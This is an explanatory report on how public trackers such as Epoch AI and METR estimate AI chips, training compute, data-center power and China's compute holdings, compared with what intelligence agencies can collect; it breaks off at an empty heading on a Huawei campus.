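# Public Trackers of AI Progress and Classified Intelligence Collection

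## The two ways of tracking AI progress

Tracking AI progress means estimating how capable the most advanced AI systems are, what went into building them, and how fast both are changing. A handful of companies build these systems and publish only part of what they know, so outsiders must estimate the rest from evidence. Public trackers are organizations or researchers that measure AI progress from public evidence (company accounts, building permits, commercial satellite images, technical papers, tests of commercially available models) and publish the results. Intelligence agencies can use the same evidence, along with classified collection, which is information gathering whose sources, methods or results are legally secret. Both groups care most about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

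Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, argued for public tracking in the institute's *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about it, and policymakers, journalists and other researchers get a "limited and delayed view".

### What an observer wants to know

An observer of frontier AI has six main questions, which run roughly from things one can count to things one can only infer.

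- How many AI chips exist, and who owns them? Chips supply compute, a word that covers both the computing capacity of chips and the amount of computation done with them.
- Where are the chips? Most sit in data centers, and analysts often give a center's size as IT power, the electrical power that its computers draw, without cooling and other overhead. A site that takes 130 megawatts from the grid might have an IT power of 100. A hidden cluster is a large group of AI chips whose owner conceals its existence or purpose.
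- How much computation did a developer spend on training a particular model?
- What can the model do? One yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Outsiders can test an open-weight model most freely, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.
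- How does the developer use its models in-house? This includes unreleased models, which a developer uses or tests but has not offered to the public.
- What do companies and governments intend to build next, and what do they mean to do with it?

### The units

Analysts measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 trillion trillion operations.

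Chips differ widely in computing power, so trackers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion compares the chips' peak operations per second in 8-bit, a low-precision number format. For example, 1,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 by this measure count as 2,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that a site Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000 H100e. H100e doesn't measure memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two clusters with equal H100e can differ in how well they train a model.

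Estimates of this sort come with a 90% interval, the range in which the estimator puts the true value with 90% probability. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6. Because growth compounds, the range widens over time. Two years of growth at a factor of 4 would multiply compute by 16, while two years at a factor of 6 would multiply it by 36. The interval also covers only the errors that the estimator thought of, so it would not account for a chip factory unknown to outsiders.

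### The public trackers and their money

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021, does the most to answer the questions about chips, sites and training. Its free databases cover more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950, over 500 large computing clusters, chip sales by vendor and chip holdings by company. It also tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits. Sevilla calls this an open-source intelligence program. Open-source intelligence is intelligence work, by a government or anyone else, that uses publicly or commercially available information.

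Most of the money on the donor list in Epoch AI's *Support us* comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million. That includes $2.74 million in March 2026 for the data-center tracker and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also earns fees from government bodies, investment firms and companies whose models it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would pay for more research in the futures where that research matters most. Because investors read its figures, these holdings give Epoch AI a financial stake in what the figures show. As a safeguard, anyone can download the data and check the calculations.

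Data that outsiders cannot check caused more trouble. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI models, in very hard mathematics. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, it did not tell readers that OpenAI had paid for it, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its model o3, and Epoch AI disclosed the terms only later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but its staff told only those who asked.

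A developer that holds a test and its answers could train a model on them, which would make the model's score a poor measure of mathematical ability. OpenAI had promised not to do this. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI described the promise as verbal, and a commenter urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. Sevilla later conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He committed Epoch AI to keeping ownership of its future benchmarks, offering AI companies equal access to them, telling every contributor where the funding comes from, and naming the funders at release.

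Those promises apply to later benchmarks and don't change who owns FrontierMath. A major revision in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI also lists two more FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, one of which is an audit of the data.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It publishes the best-known time-horizon measurements. It also runs the Frontier Risk Report, one of the few public inquiries into companies' in-house use of AI. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk from agents working inside the companies for this report.

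METR gets its money from foundations, individuals and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, plus a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free access to models and large amounts of free usage. This ties METR to the companies less than payment would, though a company that disliked a report could still make the next one harder to write by limiting that access.

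METR's access also requires it to keep secrets. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff sort what they know into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a codename. So some people outside the AI companies have nonpublic information that they did not get by spying. In June 2025, Epoch AI was still hesitant to do work that involved confidential access because it feared that nondisclosure agreements would stop it from publishing what it learned.

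ARC Prize, a foundation that AI researcher François Chollet and entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up in 2024, publishes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. Individuals, foundations and AI companies fund ARC Prize. When five AI developers became sponsors in November 2025, ARC Prize (2025) announced a panel of academics to audit its testing. Its policy gives sponsors no access to the hidden puzzles and no special influence over benchmark design, and it bars staff with a stake in a company from decisions about testing that company. However, a March 2026 copy of ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, which listed Google as a $100,000 sponsor, offered "select donors" places in advisory groups on the criteria for the next benchmark. This offer seems to conflict with the policy on sponsor influence, unless the advisers have no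 say.

Artificial Analysis, a company, compares more than 500 models and the cloud services that run them. It aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release. It earns money from subscriptions, consulting and custom benchmarking, and Artificial Analysis (2025) also advertised a service for AI launches that included "independent validation", so some of its customers are companies that it ranks. Under its stated rules, published in *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing. One of its backers, the investor Nat Friedman, also paid for the pilot of FrontierMath.

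These organizations have the best information on American companies. Much of the public work on China comes from analysts at think tanks such as RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who read Chinese policy documents, procurement notices and research papers. Foundations fund much of this work. RAND also works under contract for the US government, so some of the same analysts serve both the public and the government.

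Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for capability tests than for chip counts. A tracker can estimate chip sales without the chipmaker's permission, but testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation.

### What intelligence agencies collect

Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications, such as phone calls, e-mail and data traffic, and from other electronic signals, such as radar. An agency might intercept a message between two managers about the size of the next training run. Human intelligence comes from people, such as a recruited employee or an engineer who defects. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures taken by satellites and aircraft. Measurement and signature intelligence comes from measuring heat, sound, radio emissions and chemical traces. For example, the heat a data center gives off can indicate how hard its computers are working.

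States no longer have a monopoly on the last two kinds. In *I Spy a Problem* (2023), the political scientist Amy Zegart describes commercial satellites that detect radio emissions and the plumes of nuclear cooling systems, and others that work at night or through cloud. She notes that American spy satellites still carry more sophisticated sensors, but that the commercial ones are improving fast. Governments can buy sound recordings that reveal the condition of a shipyard, according to *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The products of interception also leak. Bellingcat, a private group of investigators, used leaked telephone records and flight data to identify the Russian agents who shadowed the dissident Alexey Navalny before his poisoning in 2020. Deliberate interception and secret recruitment are still largely confined to intelligence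 agencies.

Intelligence agencies also use open sources. CSIS recommends them as the "intelligence of first resort" but says they cannot fully replace clandestine collection. The relevant comparison is therefore between public evidence alone and public evidence plus secrets, and how much the secrets add is an open question.

Spending is a poor basis for comparing the two ways of tracking AI progress. The US intelligence budget was $89.8 billion in fiscal year 2022, about 4,000 times the largest grant on Epoch AI's list, but it covers every subject from terrorism to Russia, and the published totals do not show how much agencies spend on any one subject. Zegart argues that American agencies are losing their relative advantage despite record spending. Outsiders can hardly test such claims because, as she points out, intelligence failures often become public while successes often stay secret.

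### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence professionals call a fact a secret if someone knows it and a mystery if nobody knows it yet. Spies can steal only secrets. A standard source for this distinction is the Butler Review of 2004, the British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. In a passage that Geopolitic.ro (2024) reproduces, Lord Butler wrote of intelligence's "inability to transform a mystery into a secret". His examples of secrets were an enemy's order of battle and its intentions, since somebody on the other side knows them. He counted what a leader truly believes as a mystery.

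By this test, the number of chips in a building, the FLOP used to train a model and a company's plans for next year are all secrets, while how a government would react on learning that a rival had pulled ahead is a mystery. A model's abilities start as mysteries and become secrets once the developer has tested for them. Nobody, including the developer, knows what a model will be able to do before training ends, and some abilities stay unknown until someone thinks to test for them. An agent or an intercept could obtain the test results, but a source inside the company gives an agency no advantage on questions the company has not yet answered for itself. On those questions, a public forecaster with a good trend line may do as well as the agency.

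### Three measures of visibility

Sevilla describes the outside view as "limited and delayed." One measure of compute and one of capability show how limited it is, and a third measure shows the delay.

The share of compute located is the number of H100-equivalents (H100e) that outsiders have tied to particular sites, divided by the number they believe exist worldwide. If they believe the world holds 20 million H100e and have tied 5 million to particular sites, the share is 25%. Epoch AI's data-center database supplies figures for the numerator, and its chip-sales estimates supply figures for the denominator. A smuggled chip that appeared in the sales figures lowers the share, as it should. A chip that a state made and never reported is missing from both figures, which makes the share too high.

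The share of capability measured is less precise, because capability has no unit like the FLOP. It depends on how many frontier models, including unreleased ones, have been tested by someone other than the developer, and on how many of the important abilities those tests covered. Only public results count, which excludes anything METR's researchers know about a codenamed model but have not published. Outsiders cannot be sure how many unreleased models there are, so any figure for this share is a judgement.

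The disclosure lag is the time between an event and the day the public learns of it. METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 appeared on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*, a lag of roughly seven to fifteen weeks. When ARC Prize tests a model before its release, its policy is to publish the score within 30 days after the release, so the score can stay private until the developer releases the model and for up to 30 days afterward.

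## Counting AI chips from public records

An outsider needs a world total of AI chips to calculate what share of compute has been located. Chipmakers rarely say exactly how many they sell, so Epoch AI works out the numbers from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply most of the world's AI compute. The methodology also covers Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker.

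### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company and reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, mostly by following what the company has told investors, and then divides each model's part by an average price:

chips sold = computing revenue × the model's share ÷ average price

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. If 80% of it came from the H100 and its updated version, the H200, at an average of $28,200 a chip, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Epoch AI's 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000 gives between 2.6 million and 3.3 million chips. Prices are hard to estimate because big buyers get discounts and some of the revenue comes from complete servers, which contain other parts.

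Late in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that outsiders could use to check the method. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are close, at 7 million and 6.84 million, but the model counts fewer Blackwell chips, and a Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. If Huang's round figures are exact, the model underestimates total computing power by the equivalent of roughly 850,000 H100s. Epoch AI suspects that it credited too much revenue to the older chips or set Blackwell prices slightly too high, but it left the difference unresolved.

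The evidence on other makers is thinner. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it buys. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from the earnings commentary of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture, and divides that by a chip price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It takes its Huawei volume estimates directly from analysts. It has least confidence in its Amazon figures, which combine one company disclosure with evidence from large data centers. In most of Epoch's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

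Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put global AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026. By April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

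That figure is now well out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total stock grew at the same pace, it would have reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This extrapolation is plausible because, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

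The database counts chips that makers have delivered, some of which will be waiting for a data center to open. It also does not subtract chips that have worn out. Epoch AI thinks the omission matters little because recent sales are much larger than older ones.

### Four ways for China to get chips

Public data on China are weaker. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but this leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October it used customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and put China's share since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China. The two shares measure different things, so both can be right, but a reader who uses the wrong one could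 be off by about a factor of two.

Aqib Zakaria tried to count every source in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on China and technology. He added up four parts, in H100e:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation from press and court reports |
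| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports, analysts |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation from press reports and tenders |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

The chips China could buy legally changed with US export controls. Nvidia could sell its A100 there until October 2022. It then sold two versions with slower links between chips, the A800 and H800, until a tighter rule banned them a year later. It followed them with the H20, which has about 15% of the computing power of an H200. Zakaria, using Epoch AI's data, counts nearly 1.5 million H20s, but they add only 224,000 H100e. He left out H200 orders still waiting for approval. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that a new US rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, nearly all H200s. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so sales on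 that scale would roughly triple the legal total.

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e. Nine smaller companies made most of the rest, and Zakaria expects the estimates for them to improve as some list on stock exchanges and have to publish accounts.

The range for the total is almost exactly what one gets by adding up the ends of the four ranges. The low ends sum to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.82 million. This treats all four estimates as wrong in the same direction at once. Independent errors would partly cancel, because some estimates would be too high while others were too low. The usual rule for independent errors is to square each estimate's distance from its low end, add the squares and take the square root, then do the same for the high ends. That gives a range of about 2.2 million to 4.0 million. (The rule is only approximate here, because the errors are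 lopsided.)

The errors are probably not fully independent. All four parts use the same conversion to H100e, so a flaw in that unit would affect them all. The smuggling and rental estimates are also linked. If a cloud company in Southeast Asia buys chips and secretly sends some to China, an analyst who counts the whole purchase as rentable and the diverted chips as smuggled counts the diverted chips twice. Zakaria claims only that his total is right within an order of magnitude, which is much less precise than either range.

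### A second estimate, from demand

The next day his colleague Nick Corvino published *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* in ChinaTalk. The two had not shared their numbers with each other. Corvino's calculation starts from the work that China's AI systems do and has four steps.

1. He estimated that running all of China's AI services, such as chatbots, video generators and surveillance systems, takes 237,000 H100e working continuously.
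2. He assumed that chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number to 431,000.
3. He added 128,000 for training new models, which makes about 558,000.
4. He assumed that only 20% of China's whole stock of chips is in use at a given moment, because the rest are in transit, in new clusters, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

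Many of the inputs are guesses. Corvino estimated demand from business customers, the largest category in the first step, by scaling up figures that OpenAI published about its customers to the whole US market and assuming that Chinese demand was 40% as large. He has the least confidence in his estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. For training, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and multiplied that by 1.5 because he suspects underreporting.

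Zakaria thought the fact that both methods gave 2.8 million suggested they were on the right track. Corvino noted that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. The agreement is weak evidence, mainly because the result depends heavily on the 20% used in the last step. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. Corvino considered that whole range plausible, so almost any supply-side count within it would have seemed to confirm the estimate.

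The fourth step may also count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests. If the 20% is the share of chips busy at a given moment, as Corvino describes it, the calculation should include only busy chips, which are 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing that total by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure. The published figure holds only if the 20% is the share of chips that have been put to work at all.

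The two totals also cover different sets of chips. Corvino describes his result as China's stock of purchased chips, while Zakaria's 2.8 million includes about a million that belong to foreign cloud companies. Without those, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million.

A reader's comment on ChinaTalk raised a different objection. The Chinese government had said that the country's AI systems were processing 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would take 7.3 million H100e running constantly, about 30 times his estimate in the first step. The most likely explanation is that his rate is wrong for most of these tokens, since chips process some kinds of text much faster than others. His estimate of business demand uses the same rate, so it is uncertain too.

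### How to estimate smuggling

Nobody files accounts for smuggled chips, so analysts use simulations to estimate how many there are. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first widely used estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 17,500 to 780,000.

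In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives each unknown a range of plausible values, and a computer repeatedly picks one value from each range and multiplies them. One draw might pair 75 sellers with 1,500 chips each, which makes 112,500 chips. Another might pair 140 sellers with 6,000 each, which makes 840,000. After many thousands of draws, the middle answer is the median, and the range that holds the central 90% of answers is the interval. The accuracy of both is limited by how well the analyst chose the original ranges.

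Zakaria ran a similar simulation for 2025, with 200,000 draws. It accounted for the US ban on the H20 in April 2025, which gave buyers a reason to turn to smugglers, and for press reports such as the Financial Times's finding of more than $1 billion in illegal sales in about three months. The median was 240,000 H100e. Then US prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over a scheme that Zakaria put at $2.6 billion in Nvidia chips for China. He raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose by 30%, to 312,000. The chips had left long before, so the median rose because the charges gave outsiders new information about past smuggling.

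He got his total of 452,000 by adding this median to the CNAS figure for 2024, and he again got the interval by adding the low ends together and the high ends together. He also counted each chip in the CNAS estimate as one H100e, although CNAS had assumed that a third were weaker A100s. Epoch AI later converted the CNAS estimate properly and got 103,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published on 29 April, estimated 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Replacing Zakaria's 452,000 with this figure would raise his total for China to about 3 million.

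Epoch AI built two separate models because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China. The first model starts from the export side, where indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected schemes. It assumed that investigators detect about 25% of the smuggled volume, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

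The second model covers the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters can talk to dealers. Like the CNAS model, it multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. Its estimate was about 700,000, with an upper limit of 2.3 million. The two models share some evidence, so comparing them is a weaker check than comparing two fully separate counts. Epoch AI averaged their results draw by draw, which narrowed the final interval.

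The detection rate is the largest unknown. If investigators find 80% of smuggled chips, the public cases cover most of the smuggling. If they find 10%, smuggling may have supplied more chips than all legal channels combined.

### China's own totals

China's government publishes totals too, but in a different unit. It measures "intelligent computing" capacity, which roughly means computing for AI, in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10¹⁸) operations per second.

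- The industry ministry gave 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025, as reported in People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*.
- The National Data Administration gave the equivalent of 1,590 for the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*.
- The industry ministry gave 2,185 for the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).
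- An official at a Chinese research center for the information industry gave 2,592 for the end of September 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*.

These reports do not give the precision of the operations they count, and the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit changes the result by a factor of two. An H100 performs about 1 million billion 16-bit operations per second, or about 2 million billion 8-bit ones. China therefore had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 if the official figures use 16-bit operations, as Chinese industry figures commonly do, or about 800,000 if they use 8-bit operations. The higher figure is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but nobody outside the government knows whether the official count includes smuggled chips, older hardware or weak chips that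 Epoch AI would ignore.

The official total also rose suspiciously fast, by about 800 EFLOPS (800,000 H100e in 16-bit terms) in the second half of 2025. That is nearly as much as Zakaria's estimate of everything Chinese chipmakers had ever sold, and it came after the H20 ban had cut off most legal imports. Either officials began counting facilities they had missed before, or China gained far more chips than outsiders know about. Different agencies published the two figures, which makes a change in counting more likely.

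The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected that China's intelligent computing power would rise 87.9% to 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, roughly 14% below the official figure.

Xinhua also reported that China's computing facilities were 71.4% utilized, far above Corvino's 20%. Using the official rate in his last step would cut his total from 2.8 million to about 780,000, less than Zakaria's count of Chinese-made chips alone. But the ministry's rate covers all kinds of computing and probably measures something different from Corvino's, such as how much capacity customers have booked.

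### Where the public record stops

Company accounts provide evidence of chip sales, but they don't show who rents chips through the cloud. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would tell him. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) could only set wide limits on the amount. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted chips sold to China, chips whose owners rent nothing out, and chips that American AI developers already use. That left about 9 million that Chinese companies could in theory be renting. For the lower limit, she added up the deals journalists had reported and got 670,000. She thinks the true number is probably near the lower limit, if the reports are accurate.

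Renting chips is legal, so prosecutors won't expose it as they exposed smuggling in the Supermicro case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 37,500 H100e, or 4% of Zakaria's estimate for rented chips. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, although Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on distant chips, because of communication delays.

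In the sense used earlier, a cloud company's customer list is a secret and not a mystery, because the company knows it. The total is harder to get because the information is spread across many companies in several countries, and some customers may rent through intermediaries. King knew of no provider that reports the figure to the US government. The government may therefore have no better number than the public, unless its intelligence agencies have collected one.

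Public records also give an incomplete picture of chip smuggling. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. Public records can show that about 50,000 chips are missing, but not whether they went to China, to another buyer or to a warehouse. Officials can know about a problem before it appears in public records. According to Epoch AI, the US Commerce Department had halted Supermicro's shipments to the company at the center of the case long before the indictment made it public.

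Sales records also don't show how well the chips work. Zakaria notes that the H20, which counts as only 0.15 H100e, is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models because it has fast memory. Huawei's chips may be worse than their ratings, which come from specifications. Zakaria considers it an open question how good the hardware and its software really are. Epoch AI expects that in 2026 Huawei will be short of the fast memory AI chips need, and that by 2028 it will have fallen further behind Nvidia in performance per chip.

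Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that a single total hides differences in quality. Epoch AI now publishes a separate index of how well chips run AI models, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute in 8-bit operations, the measure behind H100e, grew 2.6 times.

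## Finding and measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Sales records give outsiders a world total of AI chips but seldom show which building a chip ended up in, so analysts who want to locate the chips look for the buildings. A large AI data center covers a lot of land, needs a large grid connection and gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's free database, which relies on this visible equipment, opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By late November 2026 it had 96 sites in several countries, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW).

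### Finding a site

Epoch AI's researchers start by searching company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases, according to its *Methodology*. For example, they learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. In images of Madison County, they then found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

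Because the search starts with text, it will probably miss a site that nobody has mentioned. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide by a trained image analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, warns that finding data centers from pictures alone may not be feasible, because many look like any other large building. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that a Harvard team did use satellite images to build a list of 403 very large American data centers, but lacked the data to study all such sites in the country.

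Trackers mostly use two kinds of satellite image. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten meters per pixel, which is enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires paid images at about 30 centimeters per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and up to several thousand dollars per image.

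In a sharp image, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

- **Cooling equipment** appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, are plain rectangles in a row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables. In China it is often inside a building, with cables coming out.

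A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. A substation alone is weak evidence of a data center, since it may serve a neighboring site.

### Permits, press releases and pictures

An American data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. Many local governments put the permit documents online. A permit lists at least the number of generators and the power of each, and the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, in which case the generators' total power roughly equals the site's peak demand. Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI sites, so it checks the figure against other evidence.

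Permits record plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Company announcements are even less reliable. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its site in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August part of the main building still had no steel. The Federation of American Scientists says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company also postponed the site's opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

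Cleanview, a company that sells data on American data centers, found a larger discrepancy in April 2026. The developer Fermi America said on its website that it had completed the first stage of construction at its Project Matador, but satellite images showed that no building had started to go up and that the site had not changed for months.

Pictures can also show that a company has built more than its permits allow. In 2024 xAI could get permits for only 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. By April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

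### From cooling units to power

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. The amount of heat that a site's cooling equipment can remove therefore indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It then calculates:

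IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

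Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, gives a rare chance to check the model against an official figure. One building there has seven cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, and each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across. From these features the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat:

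144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Both describe the towers' cooling capacity, which lies between the IT power and the total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

Omaha is one of only two sites where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were very close at both. Epoch AI also adjusted the model after finding larger errors in its reference cases, so a close fit on known sites is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for a new site would be.

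### From power to chips

If the type of chip is known, the rest is division and multiplication:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers other computing equipment. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined. The last number is the peak speed of an H100 in 8-bit operations per second. For example, at a combined overhead of 1.74, a site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. If each chip were twice as fast as an H100, that would be about 115,000 H100e.

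Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data center, and assuming a chip half as fast would halve the estimate of the site's computing power. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from its estimates of who owns which chips, and assumes that a chip starts work one quarter after its sale. It therefore assigns Nvidia's B200 to a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025. A mistake in the ownership estimates carries over into the site estimates. Some ownership estimates, including all of xAI's, come from studying sites, so Epoch AI leaves those out at this step to avoid circular reasoning.

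### Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia

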